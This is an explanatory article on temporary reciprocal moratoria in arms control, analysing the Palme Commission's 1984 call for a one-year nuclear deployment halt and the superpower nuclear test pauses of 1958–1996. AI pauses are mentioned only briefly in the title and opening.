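# Time-limited mutual moratoria: temporary reciprocal pauses in arms control, technology policy and frontier AI

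## What is a time-limited mutual moratorium, and why propose one when talks have stalled?

A time-limited mutual moratorium is an agreement between two or more rivals to pause some activity for a stated period, while each keeps the ability to resume it. Governments have proposed such pauses for nuclear tests, missile deployments and anti-satellite weapons, and others have proposed them for risky research and for training the most capable AI models. The proposals tend to come when negotiations on permanent rules have broken down, or when the activity is advancing faster than the negotiations. In January 1984, for instance, weeks after the Soviet-American missile talks collapsed, an international panel under the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme urged the two superpowers to stop deploying nuclear weapons for one year, as the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported.

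Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist, defined a moratorium in RSIS's *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024) as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities. It binds the state politically but not legally. He added that most states treat the political commitment as if it were a legal one. That assessment seems generous, since he also noted that a state can revoke the commitment at any time.

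A treaty is legally binding, but it usually takes years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, their treaty on strategic nuclear arms, in July 1991 (Bidgood and Revill, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, 2026), nine years after negotiations opened in June 1982. A pause can start within weeks, because nobody has to ratify it or dismantle anything, and it can end just as quickly.

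A freeze is a halt at existing levels, often with no end date, and it often covers testing, production and deployment together. The line between a freeze and a moratorium is blurry, because a freeze can also be time-limited. In December 1983 the UN General Assembly called on the two superpowers to proclaim a nuclear freeze for an initial five years, which the Assembly would have extended if other nuclear states joined. (The United Nations' *Nuclear-arms freeze* (1984) gives the vote as 124 to 13, with 8 abstentions.) This freeze was still much broader than a one-year stop to deployments, because it would also have ended nuclear tests and the production of warheads, delivery vehicles and bomb material.

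A state can also make a promise on its own, without asking other states to reciprocate. When China exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964, it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. That pledge has no end date and no conditions. The United States went further in 1969, when it renounced biological weapons and then destroyed its stocks. After destroying its stocks, a state cannot simply resume where it left off the next year, as it could after a pause.

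### The six terms

Suppose two invented states, Arvenia and Belmark, face each other across a strait. Each is placing missile launchers along its coast, and their talks on a permanent limit have stalled. If they want a pause, they have six things to settle. The table compares their answers with US President Dwight Eisenhower's offer of 22 August 1958 to suspend American nuclear tests while negotiators worked on a test ban.

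| Term | Arvenia and Belmark (invented) | Eisenhower's offer, August 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity halted | Placing new launchers within 200 km of the strait | Testing atomic and hydrogen weapons |
| Start | 1 March | The first day of negotiations |
| Length | Twelve months | One year, with further years possible |
| Reciprocity | Either side may resume if the other places a launcher | The other testing powers accept talks, and the Soviet Union does not resume testing |
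| Checking | Monthly overflights, and inspectors at four ports | An agreed inspection system, as a condition for the later years |
| Expiry rule | Ends on the last day of February unless both sign a renewal | Renewal year by year, if inspection works and the parties make satisfactory progress |

The first row is harder than it looks, because Arvenia and Belmark have said nothing about their factories. By February each could have a warehouse full of launchers and crews ready to move them to the coast in a week. This is the danger of breakout, meaning that one side resumes before the other can respond. Eisenhower was open about the same gap at the end of 1959, when he said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that weapon research, development and laboratory experiments would continue throughout the test pause.

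A long pause does more harm if the other side cheats or the talks go nowhere, but a short one may persuade nobody. In August 1958 the White House considered a pause of nine months instead of a year. Brigadier General A. J. Goodpaster, in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, recorded the drawback that the United States would seem to be stopping tests only until it was ready for its next series, in mid-1959.

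The reciprocity condition has to specify what counts as a breach and whether the injured side may then leave for good or only match the breach. The Soviet Union chose something like matching in 1958. It had announced a halt on 31 March, but when Britain and the United States carried on with their planned tests, it declared that it would conduct one test for each of theirs. Soviet testing soon challenged Eisenhower's own condition as well. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and a week later Eisenhower (1958) announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union was still testing.

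How well anyone can verify a pause depends mostly on the activity. A nuclear explosion or a shattered satellite is hard to hide. Cleobury pointed out in an RSIS commentary that secret preparations for a test are much harder to detect, and that outsiders struggle to know whether a country has stopped making bomb material.

A pause can end automatically, be renewed for another term, or be replaced by a treaty or regulation. When Eisenhower's pause ended, the United States considered itself free to resume nuclear testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Such a promise is easy to make and eases some of the fear of a surprise test.

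### Three ways to adopt one

A signed agreement is the slowest way to set up a moratorium, because the two sides have to negotiate one text. Unlike a declaration by one government, it can give inspectors rights of access on another government's territory. Rivals whose talks have stalled have already struggled to agree on a text, although a one-year text should be easier to agree on than a permanent one.

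They can also make parallel declarations instead of agreeing on a shared text. In 1983 the General Assembly called on the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States to halt their nuclear tests, through either one agreed moratorium or three separate ones. Parallel declarations suit rivals whose forces differ, because each can fit the measure to its own forces. The best-known pair dates from 1991 and involved cuts more than pauses. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw or eliminate most American short-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered with his own list eight days later, and no treaty ever incorporated the cuts. According to Bidgood and Revill, the two sides still communicated beforehand, with Bush sending someone to brief Gorbachev and then telephoning him before going on television.

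In the third route, one side pauses first and invites the other to follow. Gorbachev did this in July 1985, when he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January, and for longer if the United States also refrained. Bidgood and Revill list the weaknesses of going first: the other side may not follow, there is usually no agreed way to verify the pause, and the side that stopped can suddenly resume. The way an offer is delivered can also undermine it. Gorbachev's letter reached Washington one day before the public announcement, and Jack Matlock, later the US ambassador in Moscow, called this the normal Soviet procedure "when no agreement is expected".

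The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the theory behind this third route in 1962 under the name GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. The United Nations' *Study on unilateral nuclear disarmament measures* (1984) summarises his rules. The side that moves first picks a step that leaves it able to defend itself. It announces the step in advance, invites the rival to reciprocate, and carries the step out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. It takes bigger risks only as the rival responds, and keeps going for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing.

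That last rule is hard to reconcile with a deadline. A government that says "we stop for five months, and longer only if you stop too" is applying pressure as well as showing good faith, and the rival may notice mainly the pressure. Without a deadline, though, the rival can benefit from the other side's restraint without reciprocating. GRIT does not really resolve this, so anyone who designs such a pause has to choose which problem to accept.

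### What a pause is supposed to achieve

One aim of a moratorium is to keep talks going or restart them. The Soviet-American negotiations on intermediate-range and strategic missiles both stopped at the end of 1983, and in December 1984 the United Nations General Assembly still regretted the interruption. The four diplomats wrote their study while the talks were stopped. They argued that a step inviting the other side to reciprocate can restart negotiations, and that it requires no trust beforehand because trust grows as the other side sees the step carried out.

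The 1985 test pause gives this claim some support. Although it did not produce a joint halt, American and Soviet experts met six times to discuss nuclear testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two test treaties that had waited since the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill think the pause helped to revive the subject, but they are rightly cautious, since relations were warming for other reasons too. Their view of trust nearly contradicts that of the diplomats of 1984. They compare Gorbachev's offer, which the United States declined, with Bush's, which the Soviet Union took up within days, and conclude that a rival will read the signal correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. They have only three cases, and the offers differed in much besides trust. Still, the first months of the 1985 pause fit their view better, because Gorbachev was new, Washington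 hardly knew him, and President Ronald Reagan took the offer for propaganda.

A pause can also stop the parties from changing the military situation while they talk. If Belmark places thirty launchers on the coast during a year of negotiation, a draft written in January will be out of date by December. Negotiators have reasons to let this happen. The United Nations experts described the habit of "negotiating from strength", in which a government restocks and modernises before it sits down, and the use of "bargaining chips", weapons that it builds or plans partly to trade away. A pause temporarily rules out both. A government that believes its new missiles brought the rival to the talks will see that as a disadvantage.

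The remaining purpose of a moratorium is to allow time to write rules. The diplomats of 1984 complained that military technology moved much faster than disarmament whenever political will was weak, and a pause slows the technology. Cleobury's RSIS commentary gives one example where negotiations followed a pause and one where no treaty has resulted. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council announced a moratorium on nuclear tests, and negotiations on a comprehensive test ban followed. Four of them also have moratoria on producing bomb material, but these have not led to a treaty. India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear tests since 1998 without a treaty between them on testing. Rabia Akhtar, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill, considered the resulting predictability valuable in itself.

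### Who is ahead on the first day

The standing objection, at least as old as the nuclear test pauses, is that a pause favours whoever is ahead when it begins. After the Soviet announcement of March 1958, Eisenhower (1958) wrote in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* that he found it peculiar for Moscow to offer to stop testing "having just concluded a series of tests of unprecedented intensity". Reagan made the same complaint in August 1985, telling reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up.

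A country can be ahead because it has more or better weapons, or only because it has finished a round of work that its rival is about to start. The second kind of lead is enough to make a pause favour the country that has it, even when the two are otherwise equal. Either side may object to a pause, including the one that is ahead. Some in Reagan's administration saw the 1985 offer as an attempt to hold back an American weapons programme that was gathering speed, and feared it would threaten the president's planned missile defence.

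The usual reply is that the length of the pause limits the harm, and the two invented states show how far this is true. Suppose Arvenia has 40 launchers and adds one a month, while Belmark has 25 and adds two. Without a pause, Belmark draws level after 15 months. A twelve-month pause moves that date to month 27 and leaves Belmark 15 launchers behind when it ends, instead of 3. That loss may matter a great deal if the two states come close to war that year, but the delay is limited to twelve months, and Belmark knows this before it signs.

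The reply holds only if Belmark can restart at its old speed and the pause actually ends. The first is doubtful if Belmark's crews have dispersed and its parliament has spent the money elsewhere. As for the second, four renewals turn a delay of one year into five, so a side that is behind has good reason to insist that the pause lapse unless it agrees to continue. Even then, the objection still has some force. Bidgood and Revill found that timing seemed to matter in practice, and they advise governments to offer restraint when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation. In 1985 the American programme was at its height and the Soviet one had slowed, but by 1991 both sides were finishing theirs. Whether each side then gains more by keeping the pause or by cheating is a separate question.

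### Selective endorsement

Few proposals for a pause meet a plain yes or no. More often they get selective endorsement, which takes two forms.

In the first, a party backs only some of the terms. Belmark might accept the twelve-month halt but refuse the inspectors. The terms depend on one another, so this is further from agreement than it may sound. Without inspectors, Arvenia has only Belmark's word that it has stopped, and without the expiry rule, both states would be committed to an open-ended halt that neither proposed. Reagan's answer to Gorbachev in 1985 came close to this form. He was willing to discuss how to check tests, and invited Soviet experts to observe and measure one in Nevada, but he went on testing.

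In the second form, the terms are unchanged, but only some of the necessary parties back them. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Sarah Erickson, in the same annex to Bidgood and Revill, counted 54 companies in 17 countries that had endorsed such commitments, while the other major space powers had yet to reciprocate. Cleobury's explanation in the RSIS commentary was that no country objects to the idea in principle, but some do not want to support an American initiative. Similarly, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have declared moratoria on bomb material, but China, India and Pakistan have not.

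## What did the Palme Commission propose in 1984, and why was it not adopted?

The one-year halt was a response to a dispute over nuclear missiles in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing the older missiles it aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads. It could hit any capital in Western Europe but could not reach the United States. On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers responded with the "dual-track" decision to place 572 new American missiles in Western Europe while the United States offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The planned missiles were 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles (Burr, 2009).

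Both sides believed that they were restoring a balance. In June 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, that each new SS-20 replaced an old missile and that each side had about 1,000 launchers and aircraft in Europe, counting American aircraft and the British and French forces. Brandt's aide took notes of the conversation, which appear in the Wilson Center's *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009). NATO left out those aircraft and forces and compared American with Soviet land-based missiles, and by that count it had no counterpart to the SS-20.

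Talks on these missiles began in 1981 and produced no agreement. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out on the 23rd. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984), the talks on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Central Europe both broke off within the next month, with no date for resuming. NATO (1983) declared on 9 December that the allies concerned were going ahead with deployment. They said their ultimate goal was for neither superpower to have any such missiles on land.

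### The commission and its report

The Palme Commission, formally the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, had started work in September 1980. The United Nations' *Sécurité collective* (1983), a French edition of its report, lists seventeen members. Seven came from NATO countries, including the former US secretary of state Cyrus Vance and the former British foreign secretary David Owen. Two came from Warsaw Pact countries, Georgi Arbatov from the Soviet Union and Józef Cyrankiewicz from Poland. Palme was Swedish, and the other seven came from Mexico, Japan, India, Nigeria, Guyana, Tanzania and Indonesia.

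Palme (1982), in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, told the UN General Assembly that the commission's members had all joined in a personal capacity and did not represent governments. The commission therefore could not commit any government to its proposals. Palme's claim was more credible for Vance, who had left office, than for Arbatov, who sat on the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party.

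The commission adopted its report, *Common Security*, on 25 April 1982. SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) summarises the report's central idea as being that no country can make itself secure for long by its own military decisions, because its security also depends on how its adversaries react. Rivals therefore have to seek security together. On this basis, the commission proposed measures for the next two to five years, including a treaty against all nuclear tests, a ban on chemical weapons and a new treaty setting much lower levels of strategic weapons. Palme wanted parity to be the guiding principle. The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions* reported that the members thought the superpowers had already reached parity, with each ahead in some parts of its arsenal.

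The British government endorsed only parts of the Palme Commission's report. In the House of Lords on 17 November 1982, Lord Mayhew asked which specific recommendations the government now accepted. Lord Belstead, the Foreign Office minister, cited the report's exclusion of unilateral disarmament, its stress on verification, and its preference for balanced agreements reached step by step (Hansard, 1982). The government already held all three positions, and accepting them did not oblige it to do anything.

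Belstead was much less welcoming when peers asked about proposals that would have changed policy. He rejected a zone free of battlefield nuclear weapons extending 150 kilometres on each side of the Iron Curtain, arguing that an enemy could station missiles outside the zone and aim them into it. Lord Kennet pointed out that this objection applied to a different proposal, for a zone free of all nuclear weapons, and Belstead promised to look at the exchange again. He also turned down a plan for the five permanent members of the Security Council to support early UN action in border conflicts, saying the UN would rarely get enough warning. He did say that Britain wanted a comprehensive test ban, but the government's praise for the report as a valuable contribution was still a very misleading guide to its prospects.

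### The call of 22 January 1984

The commission had hoped for a breakthrough by the end of 1983, but the talks had collapsed by then. When a 35-nation conference on military confidence-building opened in Stockholm on 17 January 1984, it was the only East-West arms negotiation still under way. Five days later the commission called for a one-year halt to deployments. Palme called the suggestion remarkable at a time when negotiations were breaking down.

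According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Disarmament group urges freeze on deployments*, Edward Heath, a former Conservative prime minister of Britain, blocked an attempt to issue the call jointly with the international commission on world development that Brandt chaired. Heath said that the Palme Commission "was playing entirely into Soviet hands", and told reporters that Arbatov had originally proposed a one-year freeze on the research, production and deployment of all nuclear weapons.

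It is unclear where the commission met, which members supported the call and how it was worded. A bibliography of Palme's publications from Arbetarrörelsens arkiv och bibliotek, the Swedish labour movement's archive, lists no text of the call for 1984. It does list a newspaper article of 1 February, indexed under the commission, whose title translates as "The peoples demand that the spiral be broken". Of the six terms that a moratorium needs, the press report gives the activity, the length and the two parties, but not the starting date, the means of checking or what would happen on the last day.

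The Swedish government explained some of the reasoning two months later. In *Utrikesdeklarationen 1984*, the foreign minister's annual statement to parliament, Bodström (1984) said that a moratorium would make it easier to agree on new principles for negotiations on the size and quality of the nuclear arsenals. The government, which Palme himself led, supported the moratorium, and this is the only clear endorsement from a government.

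Two days after the call, the foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, took questions in London on East-West relations. Nobody raised the halt in the exchange recorded in Hansard (1984). David Owen, a member of the commission, asked for a summit and a corridor free of battlefield nuclear weapons. A single question is limited evidence, but if a commission member did not press for the halt that week, ministers were under little pressure to respond to it.

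It is also unclear whether Washington or Moscow replied formally, but neither acted over the following months as if it were considering a halt. NATO cruise missiles in Britain had become operational on 1 January, and those in Sicily followed on 2 April. On 20 May the Soviet Union promised to deploy more SS-20s in Europe. A day or two later it told the visiting West German foreign minister that talks on these missiles could resume only if NATO removed those already installed and stopped installing more.

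The commission's halt would have left the first Pershing and cruise missiles in place, whereas Moscow's terms in May 1984 required their removal. The proposal therefore fell short of both sides' declared terms, although people tend to remember the halt as something the Soviet Union wanted and NATO refused. A Soviet government that received a firm offer of a mutual halt might still have settled for less than it demanded in public.

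The timing was poor for other reasons too. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was gravely ill in January and died in February, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also ailing. Reagan faced an election in November, and the West German minister came back from Moscow convinced that there was no chance of talks before then. In May Palme joined five other heads of government in a broader appeal to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. But in a speech that September, he still described the superpowers' dialogue as practically reduced to silence (Arbetarrörelsens arkiv och bibliotek, 1984).

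### Was it a Soviet proposal?

Heath objected both to where the idea came from and to whom it would help. His account of its origin is less damaging than it sounds. If Arbatov asked for a halt to research, production and deployment, and the commission called only for a halt to deployment, then the other members had cut his proposal down considerably. The broader version was not uniquely Soviet either. Bodström noted that neutral Sweden had also asked the United Nations for a ban on testing, production and further deployment, with growing support.

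But the suspicion had a history. In August 1979, four months before NATO's decision, the State Department analyst Arva Floyd predicted how Moscow would try to prevent it, in a forecast that Burr published thirty years later. Floyd expected a simple opening offer, such as a freeze on deploying missiles with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. He thought it would mainly be meant to protect the SS-20 programme, but would also rally West European opposition to the American missiles. Brezhnev did propose a halt of this kind, and by 1984 Western officials had been expecting such offers for years. Psychologists have since run experiments on how far a proposal's author affects its reception, but in this case Western governments also had reason for distrust because they had already seen three years of Soviet offers to halt missiles.

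### The Soviet halts

Brezhnev told Brandt in June 1981 that he was willing to observe a moratorium on the number and quality of missiles for as long as negotiations lasted. In March 1982 he announced a unilateral pause, under which the Soviet Union would add no more medium-range missiles in its European part until the two sides reached an agreement or the United States began practical preparations to deploy its own. Andropov withdrew that commitment in November 1983, the day after the walkout from Geneva. Mikhail Gorbachev announced another unilateral pause in April 1985, a month after taking office. It covered Soviet missiles in Europe and ran until November, and he invited the United States to do the same.

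The table compares these halts with the commission's proposal. Its SS-20 figures are rough estimates for the whole Soviet Union. They are based on two counts that the Dutch government used, 378 in June 1984 and 441 in November 1985, and on a British MP's statement in January 1984 that the Soviet Union had added 108 since the talks began in 1981. Howe agreed with the MP and put the rate at one a week.

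| Halt | Terms | SS-20s in place | New American missiles in Europe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev, June 1981 | Both sides stop while they negotiate | Under 250 | None | NATO did not take it up |
| Brezhnev, March 1982 | The Soviet Union stops in its European part | 250 to 300 | None | Andropov withdrew it in November 1983 |
| Palme Commission, January 1984 | Both superpowers stop for one year | About 360 | About 40 | Neither stopped |
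| Gorbachev, April 1985 | The Soviet Union stops in Europe until November | About 415 | Over 100 | The United States did not join |

The British figures also show why Brezhnev's 1982 pause impressed so few people in the West. If the Soviet Union was adding an SS-20 a week through 1982 and 1983, it was still building up during its own moratorium. It may not have broken its word, because the pause covered only the European part of the country and new launchers could go east of the Urals. But the pause was worth little, because the SS-20 was mobile and, with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, could reach much of Western Europe from just beyond the Urals.

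François Mitterrand, the French president, had a different objection. He told Brandt in September 1981 that he opposed moratoria because 150 SS-20s were enough to destroy everything. If so, stopping at 250 rather than 350 would hardly make Western Europe safer, and only reductions would help. The same argument applies to any halt at a level that is already excessive, and it implies that the growth of the arsenals is almost irrelevant. This is a reasonable view of the military danger, but it leaves out the better chance of agreement that Bodström hoped to gain from a moratorium.

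### Would a halt have locked in a Soviet lead?

NATO's main objection was that a halt would preserve a Soviet lead. This was clearly true in 1981 and 1982, at least for land-based missiles, because the Soviet Union had hundreds of new ones and the Americans had none. Under a mutual halt, NATO would have given up its entire programme before the first missile arrived, in return for an end to Soviet additions.

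By January 1984 the comparison was less simple. Howe told the Commons that the Soviet Union had a five-to-one superiority in longer-range intermediate forces. By the table's figures it was nearer nine to one, perhaps because he left out the SS-20s in Asia. If both sides had continued at a steady pace for another year, the Soviet Union would have added about 50 SS-20s with 150 warheads. NATO, which planned to install 572 missiles over roughly five years, would have added about 115 with one warhead each. By January 1985 there would have been about 410 SS-20s against 155 American missiles. The ratio would have fallen from nine to one to under three to one, so by that measure the halt would have held NATO back badly.

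The result is different if we count warheads. In January 1984 the Soviet Union had about 1,080 on its SS-20s and the Americans had about 40 on their new missiles, a gap of 1,040. After another year without a halt, the gap would have been about 1,075. A year's halt would therefore have barely changed the Soviet lead, and NATO would have forgone fewer new warheads than the Soviet Union. This estimate is crude and ignores the older Soviet missiles that the SS-20 was replacing. But it suggests that "locking in a lead" was a much weaker objection in 1984 than in 1981, and weaker still by the time of Gorbachev's pause in 1985.

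The two camps were also comparing different things. The commission had asked for a halt to the deployment of all nuclear weapons, which would have covered strategic bombers and submarines too. Bodström judged the superpowers' total arsenals to be roughly equal and called this a good starting point for a freeze. Denis Healey, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, told Howe much the same and said that American leaders had conceded it. Howe replied that Soviet strategic missiles had more than twice the destructive power of the American ones. If Healey was right about the total, the Soviet Union could lead in one class of missile while the overall arsenals were roughly equal, and a general halt would have been fair even though a halt confined to European missiles was not. Neither man persuaded the other, and as Palme had said in 1982, only the parties could define parity, through negotiations.

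A better argument for NATO's position is that NATO would have found it harder than the Soviet Union to resume deployment after a pause. The Soviet government could resume whenever it liked, but NATO needed the consent of five host countries, several of which had large protest movements and wavering parliaments. In May 1984 the Danish parliament voted to stop paying its share of the missile programme. American officials had worried about this from the start, and a paper of April 1979 in Burr's collection warned that some allies might make deployment "hostage to the outcome of arms control negotiations". British diplomats had feared in 1978 that talks would become an excuse for not going ahead. A twelve-month halt could easily have become permanent for NATO alone. This argument doesn't depend on either side's missile count, and the commission's call, as the press reported it, did not address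 it. One could answer that if elected parliaments would not restart a programme after a year's pause, perhaps it lacked the support it needed. Howe's reply was that British voters had backed the government's policy at the last general election.

Western governments also disagreed with the commission about whether restraint should come before negotiation. The commission wanted restraint first, to make negotiation possible. Howe argued that the Russians had come to negotiate only because NATO was preparing to deploy, and that they would return only if NATO continued those preparations. On this view, a halt would remove their reason to talk. The same disagreement came up over weapons in space in June 1984, when Moscow proposed talks and a moratorium on tests starting the day the talks opened. In September, Secretary of State George Shultz rejected a moratorium in advance of talks, while Reagan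 indicated that he would accept some restraints on testing once talks were under way.

### The Dutch condition

The Netherlands was due to take 48 of the cruise missiles, and its government was badly divided over them. On 1 June 1984 the cabinet put off the decision until 1 November 1985. It would accept all 48 if the Soviet Union had more SS-20s on that day than the 378 already in place, and none if the Soviet Union had stopped adding them.

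This was a unilateral pause that invited Moscow to reciprocate, and in some ways it was better designed than the commission's proposal. It had a deadline, a numerical threshold and a stated consequence, and Western intelligence could count SS-20 bases without Soviet permission. It also solved part of the problem of resumption, because the cabinet had already committed itself to accepting the missiles if Moscow kept deploying its own.

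The offer to Moscow was rather small. To keep 48 single-warhead missiles, about 8 per cent of NATO's programme, out of one country, the Soviet Union would have had to stop deploying SS-20s everywhere for seventeen months. It deployed 63 more in that time, with 189 warheads. A government that thought only about numbers would probably also have kept deploying. The potential political gain was larger, because a Dutch refusal might have encouraged Belgium or others to refuse too. Gorbachev seems to have seen this, as his pause of April 1985 was to last until November, the month of the Dutch decision.

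The arrangement failed partly because the Dutch and Soviet governments counted different missiles. In October 1985 Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union had 243 SS-20s on duty facing Europe, the same number as in June 1984. The Dutch counted 441 because they included SS-20s in Asia and those that Moscow described as off duty, so both figures could be accurate. On 1 November the Dutch cabinet agreed to take the cruise missiles. If a pause depends on a number, its terms must define which weapons count, where they count, and what a side must do with a mobile missile before the other will accept that it has been removed.

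### Talks without a pause

On 22 November 1984, almost a year after the walkout, the two governments announced that they would discuss new arms talks in January. In October, NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1984) had noted new Soviet SS-20 bases, as well as shorter-range Soviet missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. NATO was still deploying its own missiles because there was no negotiated agreement. Negotiations opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became Soviet leader. In December 1987, he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and Russia proposed a new missile pause.

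The treaty left neither side with such missiles, which was what NATO had said in December 1983 that it wanted. Brezhnev had called the same idea a mockery of reason in February 1982. Supporters of the deployments took the treaty as proof that they had been right to refuse a halt, and their argument has some merit. The Soviet Union resumed negotiations even though NATO kept installing missiles, and it then gave up far more missiles than the Americans did. If the United States had halted in 1981, before it had any missiles in Europe, it would have had much less to trade.

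The case against a pause is weaker for the one-year halt proposed in 1984. By then NATO had some missiles in place and would have kept them. Healey reminded Howe that ministers had promised Soviet concessions as soon as the cruise missiles and Pershings arrived. Instead, the Soviet Union walked out, and there were no negotiations for more than a year. Burr judges that NATO's planners were wrong to expect the deployments to give Moscow an incentive for serious talks, though he also credits the dual-track decision with leading to the long negotiations that finally succeeded. But those negotiations succeeded under a Soviet leader whom nobody in the West could have counted on in January 1984.

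The commission's argument that a pause would make agreement easier remains untested, because there was never a mutual pause on these missiles. The timetable was also tight. A one-year halt starting in late January 1984 would have expired about seven weeks before the Geneva talks opened, unless it had led to earlier talks, and the call as reported did not provide for a second year. It is easier to estimate how many deployments a halt could have prevented. The Soviet Union added about 80 SS-20s between the commission's call and November 1985, all of which it later destroyed under the treaty.

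## How did rivals stop nuclear tests together, and what ended each pause?

The superpowers stopped nuclear tests together for almost three years from late 1958 and again in the 1990s, though they never jointly paused their missile deployments in Europe. Starting in 1985, the Soviet Union stopped testing alone for a year and a half while the United States kept testing. Because all three pauses covered the same activity, it is easier to see how their terms and timing affected the results.

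The table counts the pauses of the 1990s up to 24 September 1996, when a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature.

| | 1958 to 1961 | 1985 to 1987 | 1991 to 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening declarations | American offer of August 1958. Britain and the Soviet Union also stop | Soviet announcement of July 1985, inviting the United States to join | Soviet Union in October 1991, France in April 1992, a US law in October 1992 |
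| Stated length | One year | Just under five months | One year (Soviet Union), to the end of 1992 (France), nine months (United States) |
| Actual length | 34 months | Almost 19 months | About 60 months (Russia), 41 (France), 48 (United States) |
| Checking | Each side's own instruments, outside the other's territory | The same, plus American seismic stations in Kazakhstan from July 1986 | Each side's own instruments and, from 1995, a trial international network |
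| End | Soviet tests from 1 September 1961 | Soviet test of 26 February 1987, after an American one on 3 February | The treaty, although France broke off its pause in 1995 for a last series |

### The one-year offer of 1958

Eisenhower made his offer after experts from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August 1958 and agreed on how a network of about 170 control posts could detect nuclear explosions. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) emphasized that the Soviet experts had concurred. He said the pause itself was not a disarmament measure and would matter only if it led to larger agreements.

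A draft by Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, would have started the pause on 1 October. The final version tied the start to the first day of negotiations, and Eisenhower named 31 October as that day. The Press' *Eisenhower Pleased* (1958) reported that Moscow had agreed to talks by 1 September, so both sides had about two months' notice of the last day for testing. The United States set off more than thirty explosions in Nevada between mid-September and 30 October, and the Soviet Union tested heavily in the Arctic. A start date known well in advance gives each side time for a final burst of tests.

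The Soviet Union then tested after the date, at another site, on 1 and 3 November. On 7 November Eisenhower declared that this freed the United States from any obligation. His own condition, applied strictly, would have ended the pause in its first week, but he continued the American halt "for the time being", even though the United States had stopped before completing its own series. He added that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop too. It had already stopped, and the test of 3 November was its last for 34 months.

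The first year was due to end on 31 October 1959. In August Eisenhower extended the American halt to 31 December because the talks had gone into a long recess. Two days later the Soviet government promised not to test again unless the Western powers did first.

By December the negotiations were going badly. Eisenhower blamed the "politically guided" Soviet experts, who he said were unwilling to consider seriously how well seismic instruments could detect underground explosions. New data from American underground tests in 1958 had led American scientists to conclude that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. That meant more inspections on Soviet soil, and Moscow suspected that the Americans had reopened a settled question to get them. By 1961 Washington wanted at least a dozen inspections a year and Moscow would accept only three, and the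 control posts were never built.

The American commitment therefore lapsed after fourteen months, leaving only a promise to announce any new tests in advance. The Soviet promise not to resume testing first still stood, but it was only a declaration. Yet the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing for another twenty months. More than half of the moratorium took place after its American terms had expired, which suggests that those terms were not the main reason it lasted. Each government seems to have held back because it did not want to be blamed for resuming tests and because the Geneva talks were continuing.

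France had no part in these talks. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more over the next fourteen months. Moscow complained that a member of NATO was testing on behalf of the others. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It set off more than fifty nuclear explosions in about two months, including one of 50 megatons, the largest ever.

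### Had Moscow prepared in secret?

President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States had learned enough about secret preparations that it would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He was right about the preparations. The Soviet Union exploded more than fifty nuclear devices in two months, which required building them and getting aircraft, crews and instruments ready beforehand. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. The secret preparation therefore lasted at least seven weeks, and some of it had probably begun earlier.

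It is less clear that this was cheating. None of the declarations of 1958 and 1959 banned preparations, and Eisenhower had said openly that American weapons research would continue. Beyond the research he had acknowledged, scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, secretly ran about three dozen experiments in 1960 and 1961 in which small amounts of nuclear material briefly sustained a chain reaction. In each, the reaction released less energy than a pound of explosive would, and American officials decided that the experiments did not count as weapon tests. The United States could also test underground two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, so the Nevada site cannot have been entirely idle.

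Moscow did break its promise not to test before the Western powers. It could reply that France, a Western power, had already tested, but this looks like an excuse because Moscow had waited eighteen months after the first French explosion.

The more serious complaint is that a pause leaves a country less ready to resume testing. Kennedy argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place, and said his government had looked into doing so and found it impossible. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed. NATO governments similarly feared that missile deployments would be hard to restart after a halt, and the events of 1961 are better evidence for that fear than anything that happened in the 1980s.

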